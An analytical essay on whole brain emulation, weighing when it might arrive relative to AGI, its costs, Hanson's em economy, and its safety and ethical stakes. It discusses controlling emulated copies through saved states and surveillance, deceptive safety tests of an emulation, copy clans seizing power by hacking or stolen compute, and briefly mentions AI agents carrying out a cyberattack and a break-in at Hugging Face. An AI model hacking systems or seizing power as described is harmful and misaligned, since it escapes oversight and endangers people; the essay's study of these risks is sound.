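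### What people have said about the order

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave emulation some chance of being the quickest route but thought AI fairly likely to come first, even if emulation advanced quickly, because partial emulations could lead to brain-inspired AI. Christiano reached a similar view that year, guessing that emulation was "somewhat unlikely" and that a growing ability to learn from the brain would speed up AI instead. Sandberg's 2014 paper gives no date for AGI and so doesn't estimate the chance that emulation comes first, but it concludes that emulation could go from having a negligible chance to being "geopolitically relevant" within a few decades.

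Eth, Foust and Whale wrote a paper that looked half a century ahead from 2013. Emulation arrived in the scenario they judged most likely, but they did not predict that it would come before AGI. Eth later wrote on Manifold that he used to be much more optimistic about emulation arriving first. He put the chance at around 3%, mostly in futures where both take a long time.

Metaculus forecasters are at least as pessimistic. In October 2025, 434 of them gave a 1.3% chance that emulation would be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence. But the question, *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, resolves as ambiguous if neither route succeeds before 2060, so the forecast leaves out the long stalls in AI progress that would help emulation most.

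On those terms, the worked example gives about 6%, or 3% if b is 50%. b would have to be about 80% to lower the result to 1.3%. The forecasters may think brain-inspired AI is that likely to intervene, expect emulation later than Sandberg did, or think a stall is less likely than 15%.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a seemingly much higher figure from a survey of 67 people with relevant expertise. The median respondent put a 15% chance on the first digital mind being a brain simulation and 50% on its being a machine-learning system. But the survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so the question was about consciousness, not ability. If AGI arrived in 2035 without being conscious, an emulation in 2080 could still be the first digital mind. Most respondents (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI.

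Hanson is the main dissenter. In a talk titled *The Age of Em*, after his 2016 book, he said that he had asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had come in that time. They typically answered 5–10% of the way to human abilities, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. In his blog post *Researcher returns diminish*, he gives the same range for a typical subfield of AI and expects most others to take longer. He thought emulation could be ready sooner, within roughly a century.

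Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* gave at least a 5% chance that its picture of an emulation economy would prove a useful guide to the future. In *Why age of em will happen* he raised this to 80%, because he had concluded that AI would improve gradually, with no single team suddenly inventing AGI, and that emulations would therefore still find plenty of work whenever they appeared. He considered the book relevant even if emulations earned only 10% of world income at first. That could happen in a world where other AI already did most mental work, so his 80% is not the probability that emulation comes first.

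Hanson came closer to estimating this chance in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a set of interviews from the early years of large language models. He gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI, and guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first. This compares only two candidates, so it doesn't imply that emulation has a better than even chance against every kind of AI. According to AISafety.info, in 2024 he still expected emulations to precede other forms of cheap AGI. That prediction covers only cheap AGI, so an AGI that cost more to run than a human worker could arrive first without proving him wrong.

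Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett that emulations will come before AGI designed from scratch. By autumn 2024, 71 people had forecast the outcome on Barnett's Metaculus question about the bet, and they gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. They gave him a 1% chance of winning another bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion before 2025.

Most of this disagreement is about when AGI will arrive. If AGI is two to four centuries away, emulation would come first in nearly every run of Sandberg's model in which emulation ever succeeds. The chance that emulation comes first would then be close to 80%, or 40% if brain-inspired AI arrives before it half the time. Hanson's ordering is therefore reasonable given his dates, but those dates rest on an informal poll of researchers who saw no acceleration, and METR has since measured a clear acceleration.

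## Tracing the path from the first human emulation to superintelligence

The first human emulation could at best match the abilities of the person it copies, and it might fall short if modellers got its update rules slightly wrong. To get from there to superintelligence, its owners would have to run it faster, copy it, train and organise the copies, or edit the simulated brain. All of these take computing power, so the speed of the transition depends largely on what computers cost by then.

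### Running one mind faster

The 2026 memo puts the limit at about five times human speed on current hardware. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, assumed that cost would rise only in proportion to speed, up to about ten million times human speed. He was imagining future machines, whereas the memo describes clusters of Nvidia chips, but the speed of light will limit future machines too. If all the processors exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, a thousandfold speed-up leaves 100 nanoseconds for each exchange, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. At ten million times human speed, it travels three millimetres. Distant parts of the brain could exchange signals less often, since real nerve signals take several milliseconds to cross it, but this would loosen the limit without removing it.

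Speed also doesn't help with work that has to wait for the outside world. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain when a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest does not:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a researcher spends half her time thinking and half waiting for experiments, thinking five times faster makes her 1.7 times as productive, and thinking a thousand times faster doesn't quite double her output. A mathematician, who seldom has to wait for experiments, would gain far more. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* uses Amdahl's law to argue that a room in which time runs faster, a device from a Japanese cartoon, would have surprisingly few uses for human scientists. An emulation would avoid most of the other drawbacks that such a room would have for people.

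Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones within a few subjective centuries. At a thousand times human speed, that would take only a few months.

### Making copies and training them

A company that wants a thousand more engineers has to find or train them. With one emulated engineer, it could make a thousand copies, each with the original's skills, in the time it takes to transfer the data. In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a firm of 341 staff in which every boss has four subordinates, so 21 people fill the top three levels. One manager running 21 times faster could do all 21 jobs and would not need meetings to coordinate them.

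Copies would find it harder to pool what they learn. Hanson treats early emulations as black boxes, so nobody could merge two copies that have had different experiences. A thousand copies that had each read a different book would have to tell one another about them, just as people do. Copies would also share the original's blind spots, and Hanson wrote in 1994 that this lack of diversity might put them at a disadvantage in creative trades. Extra workers also help less when each step depends on the one before. For example, Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) argues that 10,000 people researching for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people researching the same thing for ten.

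Owners would want to copy the best people available. Hanson expects copies of a few hundred people, chosen from billions, to make up most of the emulated population. But the first scans will kill the volunteers, so there will be far fewer people to choose from at first. Even perfect selection can only match the best human.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed giving thousands or millions of copies of one emulation different educations and testing the results. The owners would copy the best performers for the next round and delete the rest. Schools can't run this experiment because no two pupils start out identical. Repeated rounds might produce people who are better educated than anyone alive, though still with human brains.

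### Superorganisms

Most of Shulman's paper is about groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He called such a group a superorganism and expected it to have two large advantages.

A superorganism could be more productive than ordinary people, who are tired, distracted or asleep for much of the day. It could save one member's state when she was rested and concentrating, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks lasting less than an hour or so. Hanson, who calls these short-lived copies "spurs", estimates the saving at a factor of two or three.

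The other advantage is that copies can trust each other. Copies of one saved state begin with the same loyalties, and deleting them after a while keeps those loyalties from drifting. Huge numbers of them could therefore cooperate without contracts or police.

Many people would refuse to live like this. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Agreeing to die so that a sibling copy can use the hardware goes further than accepting that view. But owners would need only a few willing people, because they could copy them.

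Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values have greater drawbacks than Shulman allowed. Species and human organisations achieve strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. A group that keeps restarting from one saved state loses what its members learn, and someone who is best on average across many tasks may be worse at each than a specialist. He thought contracts and property rights would provide most of the gains, since a copy could agree before its creation to a life that ends when it can no longer cover its expenses.

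Hanson's point about lost learning matters most for superintelligence. Short-lived copies suit routine work, but research needs people who remember what they tried last month. The superorganism could keep some members running, but it would lose part of the saving and some of its guarantee against drift.

### Editing the simulated brain

Running an emulation faster, copying it or training it does not change the design of its brain. An emulation would probably need changes to that design to think in ways that no human can.

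Shulman suggested altering the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expected most of these edits to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, and a few to help. Backups would let researchers discard the failures, although the failures would be people of a sort. In his Slate Star Codex review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander points out that a simulated stimulant could act on only one small region of the brain. Researchers could also test it on thousands of identical copies in randomised trials.

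However, they would be working on something they didn't understand. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, software so tangled that changing one part disturbs many others. Researchers may be able to copy a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence, but not knowing would make the copy hard to improve. In his book, Hanson therefore assumes only a limited set of "tweaks", perhaps 1,000 useful ones, and no redesign.

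Testing would also take time, because an edited person running at five times human speed would need 73 days to live through a year. No known drug gives an average student the abilities of a great physicist, and it's unclear whether precise versions of such drugs would do much better. Larger changes, such as adding cortex, might achieve more, but nobody has tested them even in an animal emulation.

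### What an emulation would cost to run

The 2026 memo's central estimate is that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100 chips. At $2 an hour each, they cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year. The memo's full range is $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The emulation needs that many chips to hold its memory, and their processors would be partly idle at human speed, so running it up to five times faster costs hardly any more. An hour of emulated thought would cost between $8,000 at five times human speed and $40,000 at human speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

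This comparison leaves out sleep. An emulation that works eight hours in every 24 also occupies the hardware for the other 16, so each working hour takes three hours of hardware time. Shulman's rested copies would avoid most of this overhead.

AI systems are far cheaper than either emulations or living people. A current model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, roughly a millionth of what an emulation would cost for the same job. This comparison would matter less during a stall in AI progress, because buyers would want emulations for the work that AI could not do. But living people could do that work too, for at most a fortieth of the price.

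At these prices, emulation would make sense only for a buyer who needed one person's thinking faster than that person could supply it. A government could run 100 copies of its best physicist for $35 billion a year. Working without sleep at five times human speed, they would do about 2,200 working years of physics annually, as much as a large laboratory. They would use two million chips. Shulman's training experiment, with 1,000 copies running for one subjective year, would cost $70 billion.

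Cheaper hardware would change this greatly. The table projects costs to 2064, the median date in Sandberg's model. The last column uses the slower of the two price trends in his 2008 report with Bostrom. The middle column assumes half that rate of improvement because memory, which limits emulations, has improved more slowly than processing.

| | Mid-2020s prices | 2064, if costs fall tenfold every 12.8 years | 2064, if costs fall tenfold every 6.4 years |
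|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for one emulation | $625 million | About $670,000 | About $720 |
| Emulations that $1 million of chips could run | 0.0016 | 1.5 | About 1,400 |
| One hour of thought, at five times human speed | $8,000 | About $9 | About 1 cent |

The cost of an hour of thought would fall to $200 in about ten years on the faster trend and about 20 on the slower one. An emulation that arrived after the late 2040s would therefore probably cost less per hour than a skilled professional from the start, and few forecasters expect one before then.

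Compression could lower the price sooner. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is about 600 times lower than the memo's central figure for emulating its neurons. A reduction of that size in both computing and memory would cut the $8,000 to about $13. One approach is to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The memo's author guesses that such a network could reproduce a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it could capture how someone's beliefs and memories develop over months or years. A compressed emulation of a physicist that could not learn like the original would not be worth running, even at a very low price.

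### Hardware overhang, and whether the change is sudden

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when the software is finished. This matters here because the cause of a delay affects how quickly later developments follow.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a common argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon lead to human-level AI. In his summary of their talk, Sandberg describes two cases. If the software is easy to develop, researchers will build the first human-level AI when the largest computers can only just run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so the change will be gradual, limited by how fast hardware improves. If the software is hard to develop, computers will be powerful enough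 years before it exists. Once it works, its owners can immediately run many copies of it, or very fast ones, so the change will be sudden.

Sandberg noted that the same reasoning applies to emulations, and his 2014 model puts numbers on it. Sandberg defines "overshoot" as the number of emulations that $1 million could run on the day emulation arrives:

| Last requirement to be ready | Emulations per $1 million |
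|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neuroscience or scanning | Often up to 1,000; several billion at the 25th percentile; 10¹⁶ at the 10th |

The first row follows from the model's design. Each project has between $1 million and $1 billion for computing, and if hardware is the last requirement to be met, that budget buys exactly one emulation. The extreme figures in the second row deserve little weight because they assume both an unexpectedly simple brain and computing prices that keep falling beyond what physical limits allow. Sandberg was unsure how plausible they were. An overshoot of up to about 1,000 is more plausible, and the faster trend in the cost table gives a similar result.

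If adequate hardware is the last requirement for emulation to be met, the first emulation would run on computers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a second would need just as many. The number of emulations could grow only as fast as factories made chips and prices fell, so employers, governments and the public would have years of warning.

If neuroscience is the last prerequisite to mature, the world may already have many suitable computers. At 1,400 emulations per $1 million, the owner of a $10 billion data centre could go from one emulated worker to 14 million almost overnight. The emulations would probably not be very fast, because having more chips does not shorten the time a signal takes to travel between them.

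Hardware arrived last in 56% of the successful runs of Sandberg's model. The newer estimates of computing needs make that much less likely, and so make a sudden change more likely than his model suggested. But the hardware overhang takes time to build up. The memo projects about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, enough for only 2,000 emulations if the chips ran nothing else. Even if neuroscientists had solved every remaining problem this year, the change would still have been gradual.

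Electricity demand could also slow progress from the first emulation to superintelligence. On today's chips, 1,000 emulations would draw about 14 gigawatts, not counting cooling, which is roughly 15 times the capacity of the largest AI data centre. In most runs of Sandberg's model, the first emulation uses far more energy than a living brain, and in some it uses more electricity than the world produces.

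In 2010 Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition, but his own later model contains one. In the version with exponential price curves, emulation arrives around 2115 with only mild overshoots, because slow hardware progress causes the delay. How smooth the transition is therefore depends more on the cause of the delay than on the date. If AGI research stalls for lack of an idea while chip factories keep running, the hardware overhang grows every year. A war that closed the factories would prevent an overhang, and a treaty that capped the number of chips would limit it.

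### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a world with cheap emulations and little regulation. He had worked out its central mechanism in 1994, using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. She agrees to a new copy whenever that copy could earn enough to find life worth living, and the copy can borrow money to buy its hardware. As copies multiply, the wage for contract law falls to the lowest income she would accept. Other lawyers can't protect their wages by refusing to copy themselves, because one willing lawyer can supply the whole market.

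In the book, Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 people had been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks were available, nearly all wages would fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware. On the faster price trend, wages in 2064 would be a few cents an hour, too little for any living person to survive on. On the slower trend, they could be as much as $35 an hour, and many people would still find work. Hanson expects people who own shares or land to grow rich from the emulations' output, much as retirees live on investments now.

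His growth forecast starts from the observation that factories can make machines quickly but nobody can make workers quickly. In a standard economic model, output Y depends on capital K and labour L:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling the machines alone raises output by 26%. If factories can make workers too, doubling both doubles output, and the economy can grow about as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson estimates that machine shops could produce their own mass in machines in one to three months. He also notes that the economy grew much faster under farming than under foraging, and much faster again under industry. Another jump of that size would give a doubling time of a week to a month. Hanson settles on one month, compared with about 15 years today, and expects the emulation era to last a year or two.

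Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a 2016 review for Econlib. He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to scarce natural resources, would get in the way, and that living people would have to fill in slowly wherever emulations were bad at a crucial task. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. Hanson answered several of Caplan's other points in the comments, but not this one.

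Caplan is right to doubt monthly doubling, at least at the start. A year of it would make the economy 4,096 times larger. An emulation economy needs chips above all, and a modern chip factory takes years to build and depends on suppliers around the world. A machine shop's ability to copy itself is therefore weak evidence of how fast an emulation economy could grow. But Caplan's own guess implies a doubling time of seven or eight years, which seems slow if millions of skilled workers cost $9 an hour or less. A doubling time of two or three years, for example, would be faster than any large economy has sustained and would still leave time to react.

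Caplan's other main objection was that firms choosing whom to copy would pick humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Most of Hanson's detailed predictions, which rely on emulations behaving like ordinary people, would then be wrong. Alexander went further and worried that employers could control the reward centres of their workers' brains. Hanson replied that control is harder than it looks, as shareholders find with the firms they own, and that nobody knows of a part of the brain that produces self-awareness and could be cut out without harm. These replies leave the worry about selection mostly unanswered. If emulations were as docile as Caplan expects, their owners would decide what the emulations work on.

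Hanson's economy would not be superintelligent in the sense of containing minds better than ours. He expects its workers to remain recognisably human and thinks innovation would matter less to its growth than adding more workers and machines. His scenario also depends on AI being less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive. Scott Alexander criticises the evidence for this on Slate Star Codex, noting that Hanson relied on informal conversations with AI researchers, set aside formal surveys of hundreds of them, and cited a study of crop productivity to argue that more funding barely speeds up research. Alexander adds that even if AI did start that far behind, the invention of superintelligent AI is one way the emulation era might end.

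### Whether emulations would build AGI first

Salamon argued that a world with emulations is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can do it faster. She thought such a world would end in either AGI or a lasting halt to research.

How much emulated researchers would speed up AGI research depends on what the work involves. Suppose the research has stalled and would take people another 40 years, half of it spent thinking and half waiting for computer experiments. By Amdahl's law, researchers who think five times faster would need 24 years, and those who think a thousand times faster would still need about 20. Extra copies could run more experiments in parallel if they had enough chips, but experiments that depend on earlier results would still have to wait for them. Emulated researchers would therefore shorten the stall considerably but might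 not end it at once.

Anyone with a working emulation can read the state of every neuron at every moment, switch off any part, restore it and try again, which neuroscientists have never been able to do with a human brain. If AGI research had stalled for lack of an insight into learning or reasoning, an emulation would be the best tool yet for finding it. Sandberg made a similar point in 2010, writing that emulations might lead to insights that set off AI development.

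Once emulated researchers had such an insight, they would probably make faster progress by building a new system than by editing their own tangled brains. A new system might also need far fewer chips. The 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model, or about 200 copies of a model that needed 100 chips. If the first AGI needed no more than 100 chips, its copies could outnumber the emulations that built it as soon as it worked. A gradual transition to emulations could lead to a sudden transition to AGI, because the chips bought for emulations would already be available to run it.

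How long emulations stayed relevant would depend on how fast AGI improved. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give about a 60% chance that AI systems automating research on AI software would compress more than three years of AI progress into a much shorter time. Emulations could hardly keep up with that pace. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that defenders of such predictions have given too little support for the growth assumptions behind them. If he is right, AGI might stay near human level for a long time, and emulations could remain competitive or even pull ahead.

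### When emulation would be the main route

The most likely way for emulations to become the main cause of superintelligence is by building an AGI that nobody else would have built for many years. This requires a long stall in AGI progress and affordable copies of the emulations, but no improvement to the human brain.

For emulations to reach superintelligence before AGI, AGI would have to remain out of reach after emulations arrived. One possibility is that AGI is so hard to design that even a large emulated workforce with a complete working brain to study could not manage it. The same workforce would then have to find edits that make the brain much better. It is hard to see how it could fail at the first task and succeed at the second, because both would ordinarily require understanding how the brain produces intelligence. Trial and error on millions of copies might still improve a brain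 that nobody understood, much as breeders improved crops before anyone knew about genes, but this would require very cheap hardware and owners willing to discard many damaged minds.

The other possibility is a ban on AGI that continued after emulations arrived but allowed people to improve the emulations. Shulman's superorganisms offer one way to enforce such a ban. Rival governments could form joint inspection teams from copies that each side had tested, and regularly restore them to their saved states so that they could not change loyalty or carry secrets home. The governments would have to agree to this while each had fast emulated researchers who could break the agreement.

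Whether emulations become superintelligent before they build AGI also depends on what counts as superintelligence. A million well-coordinated copies of excellent scientists could outperform any living person or institution in most fields, even with no changes to the emulated brains. If such a group counts, emulations could become superintelligent soon after hardware became cheap enough to run that many copies, perhaps before they had finished building AGI. If superintelligence means one mind that thinks far better than any human, emulations would need improvements that nobody yet knows how to make, and an AGI they designed would probably reach that level first.

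## Deciding whether emulation research should be sped up

Emulations would probably build AGI, so developing emulation first would not eliminate the dangers of AGI. Speeding up emulation research reduces those dangers only if emulated researchers would build AGI more safely than living ones. The research would also have to bring emulation forward by more time than it brings AGI forward.

### What makes an emulation look safer

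An emulation starts with the goals of the person it copies, whereas an AGI's developers have to give it goals and may fail. For this reason Salamon, presenting her joint work with Shulman, called emulations a relatively known quantity. Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know something about spotting dangerous people, and that brains tolerate small disturbances, so a slightly faulty copy may still be a decent person. He also thinks one bad emulation would be easier to stop than a bad AGI, since the world already contains billions of human-level minds and none has taken it over.

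The main proposal is to copy trusted people and have the copies work on AGI safety. Salamon imagined an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader's emulated researchers think a thousand times faster than people, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures. At five times human speed, the likely limit on current hardware, they would have only 20 years. That is still much better than four, though their experiments would run at the ordinary pace. Each copy would also cost about $350 million a year, so even a rich government could afford only a small team.

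Copying emulations also makes unusual kinds of control possible. Managers could test an emulated researcher many times from the same saved state, then give each copy a narrow role, making the group more predictable than any individual. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and noted that moral objections might prevent it.

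The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* disputes most of this. It questions whether an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI system, because developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have put far more effort into testing it. The first reason is weak, since researchers could read every neuron in an emulation too. The second has some force, although the cyberattack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 shows that testing doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The memo's best argument is that an emulation would be in extremely unusual circumstances. People trust a colleague because of how she has behaved in an ordinary life, and nobody knows how she would behave after dying, waking up in a computer and learning that there are a hundred copies of her.

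Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values, which would require far fewer copies. The memo argues that this is unnecessary, because language models have already learned much about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview people without killing them. Language models can also discuss fairness competently now, so Eth's 2017 argument that specifying such values to an AGI looked like a "Herculean task" is out of date. It is still hard to make sure that a system acts on what it knows about fairness, and an emulation of a fair-minded person might have an advantage there.

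### How an emulation could lose its human values

An emulation inherits a person's values only if the copy is accurate, and slightly wrong update rules could change those values. The memo says it is quite possible that uploading would produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

Even an emulation that starts as a faithful copy of a person might not remain one if it is edited. Making someone much cleverer would change the brain far more than any drug does, and Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Eth expects emulations to avoid edits that would turn them into people they didn't want to be. However, an edited mind may no longer object to the change, so somebody would have to keep an unedited copy running to judge the result.

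Competition could change which values are common among emulations, even if nobody edits them. Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because people would generally prefer to upload someone more ethical than themselves over someone less ethical. He concedes that market forces would probably outweigh this in an economy like the one Hanson describes, where employers copy whoever is most profitable. Hanson predicts that such workers would be patient, careful and law-abiding, which would help with AGI safety. But their firms would compete much harder than firms do now, and might skip safeguards they felt they couldn't afford.

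Emulation could also concentrate power. Salamon warned that a clan of copies of one person might take over by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. Power might instead go to whoever owned the hardware, who could keep restoring the copies to a loyal state. Choosing admirable people to copy protects against the first danger but not the second. Because emulations don't age, a regime that relied on them could last a very long time. *Whole brain emulation* (80,000 Hours, 2022), a career profile, lists stable totalitarianism among the worst outcomes.

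### One dangerous transition or two

Bostrom's main objection to speeding up emulation research in *Superintelligence* is that if emulation comes first, people will have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one. He expects AGI to be more powerful than emulations in the end, so people will have to get through its arrival whichever comes first.

Eth replies that the arrival of AGI would be much more dangerous than the arrival of emulations, so the effect of emulations on the danger from AGI matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if people build it without emulations, and that the arrival of emulations carries a 5% risk. Getting emulation first is then safer only if emulations cut the risk from AGI to below about 16%. At 16%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe at both stages is 0.95 × 0.84, or about 80%, the same as without emulations.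 If the arrival of emulations carries a 10% risk, they have to cut the risk from AGI to below about 11%, almost halving it.

Emulated researchers might well achieve the smaller improvement if they had a decade, but they would have little chance if AGI followed within months. That might happen if developers could run AGI on the chips bought for emulations.

### Eth's ranking of the three routes

Eth compared the expected safety of different kinds of AGI with how closely each resembles a human brain, and got a J-shaped curve. AGI designed from scratch is fairly safe, brain-inspired AI is the most dangerous, and emulation is the safest. The curve has this shape because systems become messier as they become more brain-like, which makes it harder to give them chosen goals, but human values such as compassion come only with a very close copy. A poor emulation would therefore be nearer the dangerous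 bottom of the curve than its makers might think, especially if they had used trained components to fill gaps in their knowledge.

Bostrom also considers brain-inspired AI the least safe. He at first seems undecided between emulation and AGI designed from scratch but, in Eth's reading, ends up preferring AGI from scratch. He argues that even if emulation is safer, it might be better to promote AGI from scratch, because work on emulation makes brain-inspired AI more likely.

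Eth accepts this as a general rule but would make exceptions for particular technologies. He favoured nanoscale neural probes, which he thought were nearly essential to emulation. Many emulation researchers have since turned to expansion microscopy instead, so that recommendation is now less relevant, but his general condition is still useful. He would speed up emulation only in ways that raise its chance of coming first, lower that chance for AGI built from scratch, and do not raise it for brain-inspired AI.

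The condition is stricter than necessary, since a large gain could outweigh a small increase in the chance of brain-inspired AI. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10% if emulation comes first, 20% if AGI from scratch does, and 40% if brain-inspired AI does. A research programme is expected to put emulation ahead of AGI from scratch, but there is a chance b that somebody uses the research to build brain-inspired AI first. The programme lowers the risk by 10 points if emulation comes first and raises it by 20 if brain-inspired AI does, so it is worthwhile only if b is below one third. The arguments about b suggest that it is at least 50%, in which case the programme would raise the expected risk.

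This result depends heavily on the 40% figure. If brain-inspired AI carried a 25% risk instead, the programme would be worthwhile for any b up to two thirds. Brain-inspired AI may also not be much worse than the alternative. Eth's ranking assumes that AGI built from scratch would be relatively tidy, but today's leading AI systems are very large trained networks that even their developers don't fully understand. If AGI comes from such networks, it will be messy whether or not any of its ideas came from the brain.

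### Conflict, theft and computer security

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) examines what could make emulation catastrophic and which policies might make it safer. It concludes that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers solve the problems involved. Emulation looks safer if it happens sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual and there would be less of a hardware overhang.

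They also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer. There would then be more emulations at the start, which would presumably make it harder for copies of one or two people to dominate.

Much of Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis concerns who controls processor time. They expect emulation to be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, because anyone who wants a million emulated workers or soldiers would then have to pay for the hardware. They think it is more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. A government or a clan could then break into other people's computers, run copies of its best hackers there and use them to break into more, which would give each side a reason to attack first.

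Thieves could also steal an emulation, which would amount to kidnapping a person they could copy without limit. The first emulation would be difficult to steal and run, because its 3.5 petabytes would take about a month to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and the thieves would need around 20,000 H100 chips to run it. Both obstacles will shrink as hardware improves, which is another reason to think an early emulation would be safer than a late one.

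Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation through open science and free software, provided that the computers running emulations can be secured. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, they say, openness may make emulation more dangerous. In 2014 they saw some arguments that computers could be secured, but the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents makes this harder to assume. Openness would have a drawback even if the computers were secure, because AI developers could use the published results to build brain-inspired AI.

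### The moral costs

Scanning kills the volunteer. Some people would accept this, particularly if they were already dying and believed the copy would be them. Their copies would remember agreeing to the scan, but might find that the originals had badly misjudged what life as a copy would be like.

Before then, researchers would create and discard many emulated animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of these animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy. As BioEdge quotes him, researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the paper also argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. A laboratory that followed this rule would have to justify a thousand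 test runs of a mouse emulation as carefully as experiments on a thousand mice. But emulated animals might eventually replace many live ones in medical research.

The first human emulations would probably be flawed too. Some might have lives not worth living, and somebody would then have to decide whether to switch them off. It is also hard to say what counts as killing, because deleting one of two identical copies destroys no memories, but the copies start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* asks whether an emulated human brain would have rights, and warns that without proper foresight people might treat even a successful emulation as a non-entity. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski considers separately how to protect human and animal emulations. An emulated mouse would always need someone to act for it, even if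 the law allowed emulated people to go to court themselves.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes how a company might mistreat a human emulation while trying to make it safe. In its hypothetical scenario, after AI disasters in the late 2030s, governments ban any system more advanced than the best one of 2030, and by 2080 emulation is the most promising path to AGI. A company called OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma, who is incoherent at first. The company adjusts her by trial and error over millions of subjective years, much of which she spends in something like a dream or psychosis.

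Once Emma can think clearly, OpenMind tests whether she is safe. It tricks her into believing that she has escaped, gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erases her memory and alters her brain whenever she chooses badly. It puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals hold up, and restores her to a rested state instead of letting her sleep. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in her treatment:

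- creating her for the company's purposes
- destroying unwanted versions of her
- making her suffer
- deceiving her
- brainwashing her
- watching her constantly
- exploiting her labour
- confining her
- stunting her abilities
- denying her any political voice

OpenMind might reply that Emma's life is good overall, or that the company could give her enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that a later benefit does not undo a wrong, and that pleasure for the finished Emma does nothing for the earlier versions that OpenMind deleted. They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until these problems are resolved. They don't claim that an ethical method is impossible.

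Some of Emma's suffering comes from how the company made her. A faithful copy of one willing person would not need millions of years of adjustment and could give real consent to being watched. She could hardly consent to each deception, though, since a test she knew about would show little. The scale of the testing also depends on cheap hardware. Emma goes through 10 million subjective years in just under two calendar years, which would take about a million copies running at five times human speed.

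This conflicts with the case for emulation as a safe route. Saved states, repeated testing and tight control of each copy make emulated researchers look more reliable than living ones, but they also account for several of the wrongs on the list. Developers who treated emulations as people would have to give up much of that control. Bradley and Saad think that AI systems descended from today's language models could be mistreated in the same way. There would be much less doubt, however, that a good human emulation could suffer.

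Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece about Hanson's book, raises the opposite worry. If uploads replaced people but were not conscious, the emotions and experiences that make life worth living might disappear.

### What $100 million would buy

The 2026 memo contains the most explicit attempt to put a value on funding emulation research. Its author expects AGI to come first and to outperform emulations, so emulation could help only if governments recognised the danger of going further and imposed a global moratorium. AI tools would then help to build an emulation in about 12 months, and trusted copies would work on safety while the moratorium held. Money spent now would matter if it made emulations ready just before the moratorium collapsed instead of just after.

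AI would do most of the research much better once it was that capable, so little of today's work would still save time:

| AGI arrives in | Other spending on emulation before then | Time saved by the whole field | Share credited to an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 0.3 months |
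| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 0.1 months |

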